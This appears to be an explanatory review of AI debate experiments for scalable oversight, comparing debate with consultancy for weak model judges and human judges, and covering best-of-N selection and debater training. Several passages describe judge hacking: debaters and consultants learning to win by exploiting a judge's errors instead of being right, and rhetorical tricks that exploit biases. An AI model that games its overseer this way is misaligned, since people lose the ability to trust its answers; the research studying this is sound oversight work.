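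The two judges differ in macro-F1, the unweighted average of a score for each kind of verdict. That score is twice the number of times the judge gave the verdict correctly, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times it was the correct verdict. The judge who accepts everything scores 160/180, or 0.89, on "right" and zero on "wrong", for a macro-F1 of 0.44. The judge who rejected 12 of the wrong answers scores 136/156, or 0.87, on "right" and 24/44, or 0.55, on "wrong", for a macro-F1 of 0.71. Differences in macro-F1 are usually given in points, each worth 0.01.

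Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge.

| Task | Debater / judge | Problems each solves alone (%) | Gain from debate over open consultancy, macro-F1 points (95% interval) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself (%): consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99, 98 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88, 91 |
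| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100, 100 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82, 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67, 53 |

Debate helped three pairs and had no measurable effect on two. For those two, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points, but not one as large as the gains in the other three. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 points less often than after consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. The critic gave them specific evidence against an answer, such as an input on which a program fails or an example grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit.

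Opus 4.5 had a different bias when it saw only the proposer's answer, rejecting too many correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening statement made it accept correct solutions 33 points more often.

A judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as one who read the whole debate, and on the three pairs that gained, the two versions led to the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the code problems, a second independent consultant did not help as the critic did. It made no detectable difference for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller one 5.6 points worse. So the gain does not come merely from giving the judge more to read or from using more compute.

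### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with what they call a usable advantage, which has two requirements. A developer could check both before relying on debate.

The check compares the macro-F1 of the critic and the judge when each labels the same proposed answers as right or wrong. The judge does this without any speeches. The critic must score higher, or the judge has nothing to gain by listening to it. In the two pairs that failed, the scores were within about a point of each other.

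This test is narrower than asking whether the debater is the better model. When answering on its own, the 35B Qwen debater scores 13 points higher than its 4B judge. That is a wider margin than the 122B model has over the 35B, but only the 122B and 35B pair gained from debate. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was also not enough, because that was true of the models in every pair, including the two that failed.

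The judge must also test the critic's objection by working through the failing input or the inconsistent grid itself. Elasky and colleagues used a questionnaire to review samples of transcripts, recording whether the judge had done its own derivation before reaching a correct verdict. The three judges that gained had done so in at least 88 per cent of the reviewed verdicts after a consultancy or a full debate. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 per cent after consultancy and 31 per cent after debate. Once a critic had spoken, it mostly summarised what each side had said.

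In the pairs that gained from debate, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. If debate makes a judge about as good as the critic, the gain is roughly the gap between the critic and the judge alone, so it follows almost by arithmetic that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge. Improving the judge should then shrink the gain, and it did when Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts on the largest Qwen pair's code debates with a stronger judge and with a simpler judging prompt.

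| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

When the judge's prompt is changed, debate scores barely move, while consultancy scores rise by almost 13 points. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's self-defence and to build its own proof of any error. The 35B judge handled those instructions badly when it heard only the proposer, so part of debate's reported gain came from an artificially low consultancy baseline. Elasky and colleagues take 7.3 points as the sounder estimate for this pair. They did not rerun the puzzle pairs this way, so those gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points were each measured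 with only one prompt. The gain nearly disappears when the judge is as strong as the debaters, which also fits Kenton and colleagues' result for Gemini Pro 1.5 judging copies of itself.

The claim about checking is less secure than the claim about the better critic. In a later summary of the work, the team reported that the 35B judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since a good critic errs mainly on those. But the team concluded that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time, even though it was one of the judges that did some checking in nearly every reviewed verdict.

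### Five pairs

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs can establish little, and they call their condition a hypothesis well supported within their own experiments, not a law. Both requirements held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the data cannot show whether a better critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether careful checking helps when the critic is no better. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the code, and both puzzle pairs used frontier models, so the condition may partly reflect general ability.

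Every judge also came from the same developer as its debater, and usually from the same model family. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research appears, pointed out that related models may follow each other's reasoning more easily, but may also share blind spots, so that the critic misses what the judge misses. The team thought shared blind spots more likely and said it would test mixed pairs.

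In June 2026 the team added competition mathematics, using the same three pairs as on code. The larger Qwen pair gained from debate again, and the smaller one again did not. But gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code, now did better with debate than with consultancy, so whether debate helps is not a fixed property of a pair of models.

On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored higher after debate (0.746) than after consultancy (0.682), but no higher than when it saw only the proposer's answer, with no speeches (0.750). Hearing the proposer defend its answer lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to about the same level. For the three pairs that gained on code and puzzles, however, the critic's opening statement added 14 to 18.5 points over the bare answer.

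### Is it still a debate?

In the same LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised a more basic objection. He said that a critic is not an adversary if it may agree with the proposer and both debaters can read the reasons for its stance. The arrangement looked to him like a grader with some scaffolding. He argued that scalable oversight needs evidence about the adversarial case, because without it researchers are only comparing ways of prompting a grader.

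The team agreed that its format was collaborative. It said it had chosen this format partly because forcing the critic to disagree would make the comparison with open consultancy unfair. It wants to train models under both this format and a zero-sum one. In the reward scheme it sketched for the collaborative format, the proposer and critic win or lose reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree and are right, and both lose reward when they agree and are wrong.

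That last rule is meant to stop the pair from avoiding trouble by agreeing with each other, but it works only if someone can tell when both are wrong. A hidden test can do that for code, but on the tasks that motivate the research, the judge would have to do it without hearing any dissent. The objection therefore seems right about what the experiment leaves out. Elasky and colleagues measured how much a weak judge learns from a capable critic that is trying to be correct, but not whether the judge could withstand one that is trying to win.

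The same researcher also worried that macro-F1 might exaggerate debate's advantage. The score favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly spread, and consultancy makes judges lean towards "right", so debate could look better even if both judges were guessing. The team responded with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. Random guessing at each judge's own acceptance rate would give a macro-F1 of 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the measured fourteen.

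It also gave the gains in plain accuracy, which were 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus on the puzzles, and 1.3 and 0.6 for the two pairs that had shown no gain. The same three pairs gained under either score, though Qwen's gain in accuracy was only about half its gain on the other score.

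## Can a model judge stand in for a human judge?

Elasky and colleagues used only models as judges, as did Kenton and colleagues in 2024. A model can stand in for a human judge in a weak sense if it ranks protocols as people would, and in a stronger sense if it also accepts and rejects the same arguments. Predicting how training against human judges would go requires the stronger sense, because a debater in training adapts to its judge's particular errors.

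Khan and colleagues had both people and GPT-4-Turbo judge debates about hidden stories, and the two kinds of judge agreed that debate worked better than consultancy. But those judges had no opinions about the stories and no way of knowing the answers beforehand. Two other studies had people and models judge claims about the real world, where a judge may already believe something false.

### A hundred questions about unfamiliar science

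Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions, ten on each of ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computing and the printing of human organs. Each topic has a true general claim and a false one, and each question offers two specific statements, one fitting each claim. On supersonic flight, the false claim is that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. In one question on this topic, the false statement is that the United States funded exploratory research in the 1970s and concluded that commercial supersonic flight was not viable, while the true statement is that it banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources and wrote the false ones to match in length and detail, but no domain expert checked them.

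Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. The debaters had no text hidden from the judge, so the judge's disadvantage was in knowledge and skill. Each debater also had to argue consistently with its general claim, because the researchers feared that a model trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards its opponent's position.

The study recruited about 690 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and kept 507. Each person first picked one of the two general claims, then one of the specific statements, giving a confidence from 0 to 100. They then read one debate, or questioned one consultant, and answered again. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to see whether a changed belief would carry over.

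| Condition | People | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Moved from right to wrong | Moved from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 18 | 16 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 11 | 18 |

Human accuracy rose after debate, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), and fell slightly after consultancy, which was not significant (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy but consultancy does not.

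### Did debate beat consultancy for people?

Both tests compare each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other group. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ. Carro and colleagues directly tested debate against consultancy for one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no difference. They report no such test for human judges, even in the appendix.

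The published counts are enough for a rough version of the missing test. People were right 8.9 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy, but the groups were so small that the 95 per cent interval runs from about −6 to +24 points. The difference in gains was larger, at 18.8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36. That difference is just significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it would probably not remain significant after a correction like the one the researchers applied to their other tests.

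The two calculations disagree because the groups started ten points apart. The debate group began at 41.3 per cent, which is below chance, so it had more room to improve. Part of the gap arises because 60 per cent of the consultancy group held the true general claim, against 51 per cent of the debate group. Most of the rest comes from people who held the false general claim. Before any arguments were made, they were right 37.5 per cent of the time in the consultancy group and 20 per cent in the debate group. A gap of this size could easily be chance, but the researchers describe randomly assigning people to subtopics, not to protocols. They also adjusted pay during the study, and it averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate.

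The last two columns of the table are more informative, because they separate people who started right from people who started wrong. Of the 38 people who were right before the debate, four gave up their answer, compared with 18 of the 41 who were right before consultancy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). Among those who started wrong, 35 per cent moved to the right answer after debate and 41 per cent after consultancy. So debate corrected people no more often than a single consultant did, despite the paper's title. It seems to have kept people who were already right from being talked out of their answer, whereas half of the consultants were arguing for the wrong one. This comparison is post hoc and uses subgroups of about forty people, so it would need a new experiment to confirm it.

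Debate did not make people good judges either. The group gave 53 right answers out of 92, or 58 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 47 to 67 per cent, which includes chance. Those who began with the false general claim finished at 44 per cent. Consultancy raised people's average confidence the most, from 57 to 73, while their accuracy slipped. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

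The result for the related questions was 58.4 per cent, almost the same as for the debated ones. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to show that they are alike.

### Eight model judges

Eight models, five proprietary and three small open ones, judged the same debates. In one condition the models were given no prior belief. In another, the researchers wrote either the true or the false general claim into the model's instructions as its prior belief, so that half of the judgments started from each. The table gives accuracy before and after debate, and its last column covers only the judges with the false belief. For comparison, it includes figures for human judges, whose beliefs were their own.

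| Judge | No belief given (%) | Belief given, all judges (%) | False belief only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 41.3 → 57.6* | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9* | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* | 3.5 → 20.2 |
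| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 53.1 → 51.3 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 63.1 → 43.8* | 44.7 → 13.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5* | 44.2 → 39.8 | 11.3 → 17.5 |

An asterisk marks a change that stayed significant after correction, in the first two columns of figures only.

Debate appears to help if GPT-5.2 stands in for the human judge and to do serious harm if Gemma does. When beliefs are added, GPT-5.2 no longer gains from debate, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro do. No model matches human judges in both accuracy and gain from debate. Among the model judges that gained, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a belief comes closest to people's final accuracy, but it starts nine points higher and gains about 10 points, compared with their 16.

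Before any argument, the untreated models were also far more accurate than people, who were right about 48 per cent of the time. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debater could tell them little that was new. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks, and less when the judge must revise a belief. This fits the gains that models showed on hidden stories.

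They also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in capability nor too far below them, which would make Claude Sonnet 4 too close and the open models too weak. GPT-5.2's result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It is newer than Sonnet 4 and presumably at least as close to the debaters, yet it was the only untreated judge that clearly gained.

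A plainer explanation for the open models' results is that these judges strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Each debate was shown in both orders, and untreated Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the true side opened and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Averaging over both orders removes the bias from the comparison of sides, but the judge still mostly follows position instead of weighing arguments. Much of the apparent harm from debate in these models comes from giving them a long text with two halves.

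Consultancy affected Claude Sonnet 4 in yet another way. When its instructions contained a true belief, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent after consultancy, and when they contained a false one, its accuracy rose from 11 to 21 per cent, as expected of a judge that partly defers to whoever is speaking. Debate moved it slightly further towards the belief in its instructions.

### Does it help to have several judges?

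Carro and colleagues also asked whether a panel does better than one judge. For people, they simulated panels by sorting 216 participants who had already judged debates alone into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then took each group's majority verdict. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains are significant. The researchers single out weighted voting as the best protocol for people, though after the debate it was right in just two more of the 72 groups than plain voting.

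The gain of 19 points for majorities of three is larger than the gain for individuals because majority voting magnifies changes in individual accuracy. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is the three-person case of Condorcet's jury theorem. Near *p* = 0.5 this curve has a slope of 1.5, so the majority's accuracy changes by about one and a half times as much as an individual's. Of the 216 people, 19.9 per cent moved from wrong to right and 6.9 per cent from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points. The expected gain for majorities is therefore about 19.5 points, and the measured gain was 19.4.

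Voting therefore only made the same effect of debate more visible, by lowering a starting score that was below one half and raising a final score that was above it. Three people voting are still more accurate than one when each is right more often than not, but they take three times as much reading time.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In a separate condition, people who had read a debate chatted for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the chat and 62.2 after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, a person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite statements. People's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

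Panels of models gained less than panels of people. Majority voting raised accuracy from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two with one belief and one with the other, and from 52.5 to 56.3 per cent for seven copies. Neither change was significant. The formula predicts roughly this result, because the researchers had given half of all judges a false belief, which held average accuracy near one half, where a majority vote adds almost nothing. When they required three copies to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, because judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not it was right.

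A panel of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent by deliberating, while a panel of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The mixed judges also had different demographic profiles in their instructions, so the experiment does not show whether the mix of models or the mix of profiles helped.

The theorem requires independent errors, which is a difficulty for any jury made of models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised judging model with three language models on the same items from a health benchmark. When the specialised model was wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 55.8 per cent of the time, against the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A jury whose members make the same errors is little better than one judge, and a debater that has learned to exploit one member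 may well have learned to exploit the rest.

### People and their simulated doubles

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong opinions. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. Copies of GPT-4o debated whether each claim was true, or a single copy argued for an assigned verdict. The models could cite accurate and misleading web sources, and the judges could question the models but not open the sources.

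The researchers picked 68 judges from a survey of 650 people. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Like Carro and colleagues, the researchers recorded each judge's verdict before and after the session, but they also compared the two protocols directly, which Carro and colleagues did not do.

| Judges | Consultancy, before → after (%) | Debate, before → after (%) |
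|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Mainstream | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |

The overall ten-point difference after the session is significant (p < 0.01), but the 4.7-point difference among sceptical judges is not (p = 0.2). The test of whether mainstream judges benefit more than sceptics is inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The order of the sessions and the selection of judges, both described in the appendix, weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate figures therefore come from more practised and more careful judges. The similar starting scores suggest that these judges knew little more about the claims beforehand, but careful judges might learn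 more from any session. Comparing the 51 judges' debate results with their own consultancy results would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

Even so, the pattern of switching matches that of Carro and colleagues' judges. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. At every level of initial confidence, judges abandoned right answers less often after debate than after consultancy, but they corrected wrong answers at rates that did not differ significantly. Consultancy did harm largely when the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started right; only 49 per cent of those judges kept their answer. The two studies differ in subject, debaters and recruitment, so their agreement about switching is better evidence than either study's main comparison.

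Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models. GPT-4o, given no special instructions, was right 69.8 per cent of the time after debate, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. On average accuracy, either model looks like an excellent substitute. Debate also beat consultancy for every type of judge.

The researchers also compared verdicts case by case, which tests the stronger sense of standing in. GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 67.9 per cent of the debates, only ten points more than the 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) expected from two judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent errors. After consultancy, it agreed with the human judges 52.2 per cent of the time, close to a coin toss. The averages match, but the errors largely fall on different cases, so a debater that learned to fool GPT-4o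 would learn only a little about fooling these people.

*EuroExec* (2026) found a similar gap outside debate when people and a model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, scored answers to executive decision tasks. The model's scores correlated with the human scores more strongly than people's scores did with one another. But the model rated the best systems too high and the worst too low, which widened the spread of its scores and strengthened the correlation.

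### Two ways to give a model a belief

To imitate human judges more closely, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas, each based on a real participant's survey answers. A persona included the person's age, gender, education, politics and religion, and their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, such as whether masks give real protection. These judges were right after 78.5 per cent of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 per cent when they did not. Both figures are significantly higher than the human judges' score.

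The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models, but the persona fails as an imitation of a person. A persona built from a person who is right 70 per cent of the time should also be right about 70 per cent of the time, and should agree with that person more often than a model without a persona does. After debate, the persona agreed with the person slightly less often than the model without one did (66.1 per cent against 67.9). It agreed more often only after consultancy (64.7 per cent against 52.2).

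Carro and colleagues' instructions had the opposite fault. They gave the model a single general belief and told it to respond authentically from that perspective. The model was to set aside its general knowledge and judge only by that belief and the debate, though it could change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The models' first answers matched the assigned belief 87 per cent of the time, whereas people's specific answers matched their own general belief 67 per cent of the time. After debate, the five proprietary models assigned the false belief were right between 6 and 27 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who held it.

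The difference probably comes from how far each belief determines the answer. Somebody who thinks that masks work may not know whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, so Rahman and colleagues' personas left the model free to use what it knew. Carro and colleagues chose beliefs that nearly dictate the answer and told the model to rely on them. They concede that some of their mixed results may come from a model trying to follow conflicting instructions rather than a judge revising a belief.

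With the open models, they also kept the model's activations within a range typical of a chosen character, such as a physicist or somebody afraid of flying. The match between belief and answer was weaker than in people when they used this method alone (58 per cent), and stronger than in people when they combined it with written instructions (up to 79 per cent). Debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any open model under any of these methods. A method that matched people on this measure would still need to be checked against people's actual verdicts, as Rahman and colleagues checked their method.

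### What the substitute leaves out

Human judges get tired and skim, but neither study provides much evidence about how this affects their judgments. Carro and colleagues kept each turn to 100 words to hold their readers' attention, gave each person a single debate, and discarded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Rahman and colleagues also removed unusually short sessions. Both studies therefore describe people at their most attentive. A debater that wins by exhausting the reader would do badly in these experiments but well against a reviewer with forty pieces of code to approve before lunch. Model judges also make errors, such as the open models' bias toward the first speaker, but these don't follow the human pattern.

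Using a model judge can also limit which errors an experiment detects. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies whether rhetorical tricks that exploit human biases give one side an advantage in debates with known answers. It kept only debates in which the trick had moved a model judge towards the intended side, though it notes that some biases of model judges resemble human ones and others do not. This screening would have excluded any trick that works on people but not on models.

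Prior belief is the difference between model and human judges that researchers have tried hardest to close. People tend to favour evidence for what they already think, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats as a challenge for scalable oversight. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used only a model as judge, Carro and several of the same colleagues warned that a model probably fails to replicate human judgment where the judge's beliefs play a large part. Their later experiment supports this, including in how confidence related to accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, those who reported confidence of at least 85 were right 75 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for all judges. The models' confidence mostly followed the belief they had been given, so models with a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers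 than in their right ones.

The last difference between model and human judges is in what they know that the debaters do not. A model judge has read much of what the debaters have read, and in Carro and colleagues' study it often knew the answer before they spoke. People knew less about exascale computing, but a supervisor usually knows things that no training text contains, such as what she wanted the code to do, or that the customer will never accept an elegant solution. Such knowledge can help a judge catch a mistake that two fluent debaters share. It played no part in either study because the questions had answers in public sources, and comparing people with models on such questions will tend to make the model look like the better judge.

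## What changes when debaters are trained to win?

Nearly all the model debates so far were inference-only, meaning the models weren't trained on the verdicts. In the theory of debate, the verdict is a reward, and training on it changes the debaters until neither can do any better against the other.

Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal includes a proof that, if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the guarantee from the proposer's side. For suitable problems, a proposer has a winning strategy if and only if its answer is correct.

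Prompted models rarely play their best strategies, so experiments on them test weaker play than training might produce. A judge may do well because the model lies badly, as GPT-4 did in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, or do badly because the model missed a flaw that it would have learned to find in training. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues note in their later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that their null result on rebuttals doesn't show that rebuttals are worthless in training.

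Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it, which is why *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight. The proof also assumes a judge who applies the rules without error, so it does not account for judge hacking.

### Selecting winners without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate results in 2026, used best-of-N sampling to imitate training, since both make winning arguments more common. Khan and colleagues had already strengthened debaters this way, but they used multiple-choice questions and measured the judge's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment let a proposer write its own answer and measured the accuracy of that answer. The proposer's accuracy can improve even if the judge's doesn't, as long as the verdicts favour right answers on average.

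For each question, the proposer writes 50 answers and a critic writes 50 critiques of each. The judge reads each answer with each of its critiques and scores the probability that the answer is right. The procedure then calculates each answer's expected score, assuming that the critic draws a few critiques and uses the one that lowers the judge's score most. Finally, it assumes that the proposer draws a few answers and submits the one with the highest expected score, and calculates the probability that this answer is correct.

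Suppose the harbour-log question produced two answers and three critiques of each, with these invented scores from the judge.

| Answer | No critic | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average after a critique | Lowest after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Seven (right) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With no critic, the proposer does best by submitting "eight". If the critic picks one of its critiques at random, "seven" scores higher on average. If the critic always uses its best critique, which for "eight" is the one that mentions the 11:40 departure, "seven" wins by a wider margin. In this example, adding a critic corrects the answer, and strengthening the critic doesn't change it again.

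The experimenter can set how strong the selection is by choosing n, the number of answers drawn at random before the best is kept. If N answers are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the answer of rank r is selected with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 answers, best-of-10 selection picks the answer the judge scored highest 18 per cent of the time and one of the top five 65 per cent of the time. One pool of samples can therefore represent debaters at many levels of optimisation.

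The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic, and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as judge. Its 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in the formal language Lean, chosen because Sonnet solved them at most 60 per cent of the time. With a rebuttal added, each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500.

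When the proposer optimised against the judge alone, it won more often on the programming problems but was right less often. On the grid puzzles, the same optimisation raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. A rebuttal turn helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Giving the proposer as many extra words of reasoning as the debate used fell short of debate on programming and puzzles but did better on the proofs.

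Using selection to strengthen the critic or the rebuttal barely changed accuracy. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on a critic that improves along with the proposer. A follow-up by one of the researchers compared two uses of the extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a steadier score, which a panel of cooperative reviewers could also provide.

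The experiment could have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic, because stronger selection from a fixed pool makes the estimates noisier. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input that makes the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selection made the outcome worse.

A more serious limit of selection is that it optimises each question separately. Training changes one set of weights over many questions, so a trick that works on the judge across questions can spread. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. They suggest this is because a judge's exploitable errors are much the same from one question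 to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Selection may therefore understate judge hacking.

### Training on hidden stories

The first training studies returned to QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported one in its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The study used reinforcement learning with two copies of a Claude 2 model. Each copy wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. The judge, also built from Claude 2, chose between the answers. The winner's reward and the loser's penalty both equaled the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers.

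Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, and the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 steps. A judge with the same training that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. However, the researchers were training the judge on the correct answers at the same time, and debater strength had no clear effect on the accuracy of its verdicts. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the judge's training, which requires questions with known answers. Anthropic proposed training the judge on such questions and then freezing it while the debaters learned a new task, but had not yet done so.

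In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, then kept it fixed. The fine-tuning was needed because the judge's confidence would be the reward, and the original model gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with an advisor 72 per cent of the time before the advisor had any consultancy training.

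Arnesen's interim report, *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), describes an earlier version of this judge. Fine-tuning lowered its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.17. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the judge. They were trained mainly with a form of preference training, which shows a model two responses and makes the better one more likely. At each of its two turns, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The debate continued from each speech to the end, and the speech's score was the judge's average final confidence in that side.

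The standard method records only which speech did better. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also used the size of the difference, setting the target probability of preferring the first speech to σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards of the first and second speeches, σ is the logistic function and γ is a constant, set to 7 for debate. If the first speech leads to a confidence of 0.7 and the second to 0.5, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

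The fully trained debater won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions, while the version before preference training won 31 per cent. The judge was four points more accurate when it heard the fully trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way became more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

To find out which part of debate mattered, the researchers compared it with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions.

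| Procedure | What the judge reads | Accuracy over all versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One advisor arguing for an assigned answer | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | An advisor for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72 |
| Double consultancy | Both advisors together | 75 |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77 |

Of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate, four points come from hearing a case for each answer and three from reading the two cases together. That leaves two points for the features specific to debate, which are replies and training against an opponent. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Double consultancy had also matched debate in the interim report's one-turn experiments (p = 0.38).

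The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the starting version, while the consultant quoted less after training and repeated itself more. This fits the retrieval account of the earlier QuALITY results, since debaters rewarded for winning learned to show the judge more of the text. Debaters' win rates before the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates before an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned more tactics that worked only on the judge they trained with.

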